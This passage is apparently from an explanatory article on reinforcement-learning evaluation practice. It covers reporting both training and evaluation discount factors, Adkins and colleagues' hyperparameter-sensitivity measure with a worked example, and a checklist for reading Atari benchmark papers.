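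Atari scores alone don't show why one system beat another. If the winner used a longer horizon, its higher score is weak evidence for its new network or update rule. A high Atari score also doesn't show that the system will do well on other tasks. Hessel and colleagues took an agent with the usual Atari settings, including reward clipping, a fixed discount and a fixed frame skip, and trained it on 28 simulated control tasks without further tuning. An agent that learned its own discount and action lengths, and used Pop-Art instead of clipping, did much better on average, although the two kinds of settings had been mostly competitive on Atari.

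Finally, the score may not measure what matters. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop, as the boat in CoastRunners did. Agents with the same score can also play quite differently, as the Pong agents apparently did.

### Reporting both discount factors

Castro recommends that every paper state the discount factor or factors used in training, γ_train, and the one used in the score, γ_eval. Some agents learn with more than one discount factor at a time. Algorithms may differ in γ_train, but a comparison must use the same γ_eval for all of them. For BTR, γ_train is 0.997 and γ_eval is 1.

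Reporting both discounts takes one line and shows how the two objectives differ. Atari papers also need to give the frame skip, since a γ_train of 0.99 can mean a horizon of 1.7 seconds or 6.7. The discounts don't show whether rewards were clipped or how lost lives were handled, so two papers could report the same pair and still have trained their agents on different rewards. These details are covered by Castro's broader recommendation to report the full specification of the environment, all hyperparameters and the software versions.

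### Measuring how much a score depends on tuning

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure of how much an algorithm relies on separate tuning for each task. They first rescale the scores so that tasks are comparable. Sensitivity is the average score with the best hyperparameters for each task, minus the average score with the best single set of hyperparameters for all tasks.

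Suppose algorithm X has two possible settings, and algorithm Y scores 0.85 in both games whatever its settings.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, first setting | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| X, second setting | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| X, best setting for each game | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Y | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

X has a sensitivity of 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, and Y has a sensitivity of zero. X wins if the researchers tune each game separately, and Y wins if they have to use one setting for both games.

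Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants that normalise some of its quantities. They tried 625 combinations of settings on five simulated robots, with 200 runs of each, or more than 4.3 million runs in total. No variant both improved the tuned score and reduced sensitivity. All three ways of normalising the advantages raised the score but also made the algorithm more dependent on tuning, which a comparison of tuned scores alone would not have shown.

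A second measure is the number of settings someone has to tune separately for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some variants, tuning three of the four settings worked about as well as tuning all four.

Both measures depend on which tasks and values the researchers include, and both treat all settings alike. The PPO study covered two learning rates, the entropy coefficient and λ, which sets the balance between real rewards and estimates, but not γ. The entropy coefficient changes the objective, but the measure can't distinguish its effect from that of a learning rate. A setting that changes how an agent plays but not its score would have a sensitivity of zero.

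### What to look for in a paper

Someone reading an Atari paper can check a few things before treating a higher score as evidence of a better algorithm:

- **The training problem.** The paper should give γ, the frame skip, the treatment of rewards and lost lives, and the action set for every algorithm in the comparison, including any whose scores come from older papers. If it names only a library, the defaults apply, and these may differ from the ones behind the older scores.
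- **Who got the tuning.** A new algorithm with a carefully chosen γ should face a baseline whose γ the researchers chose with equal care.
- **The range of values.** Patterson and colleagues advise checking whether the best value lies at the edge of the range, as it often did for the agents that trace nerve fibres. A better value may then lie outside it.
- **Fresh runs.** They also recommend running the chosen settings again before reporting a score, because the best of many settings may owe its place to luck.
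- **The choice of games.** Machado and colleagues recommend tuning on some games and testing on others. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of the Atari games and found that the ranking could change with the subset, so results for each game are more informative than one average.
- **The amount of training.** Machado and colleagues prefer to count frames instead of episodes. In many games a good player survives longer, so an agent that learns early would get more experience from the same number of episodes.
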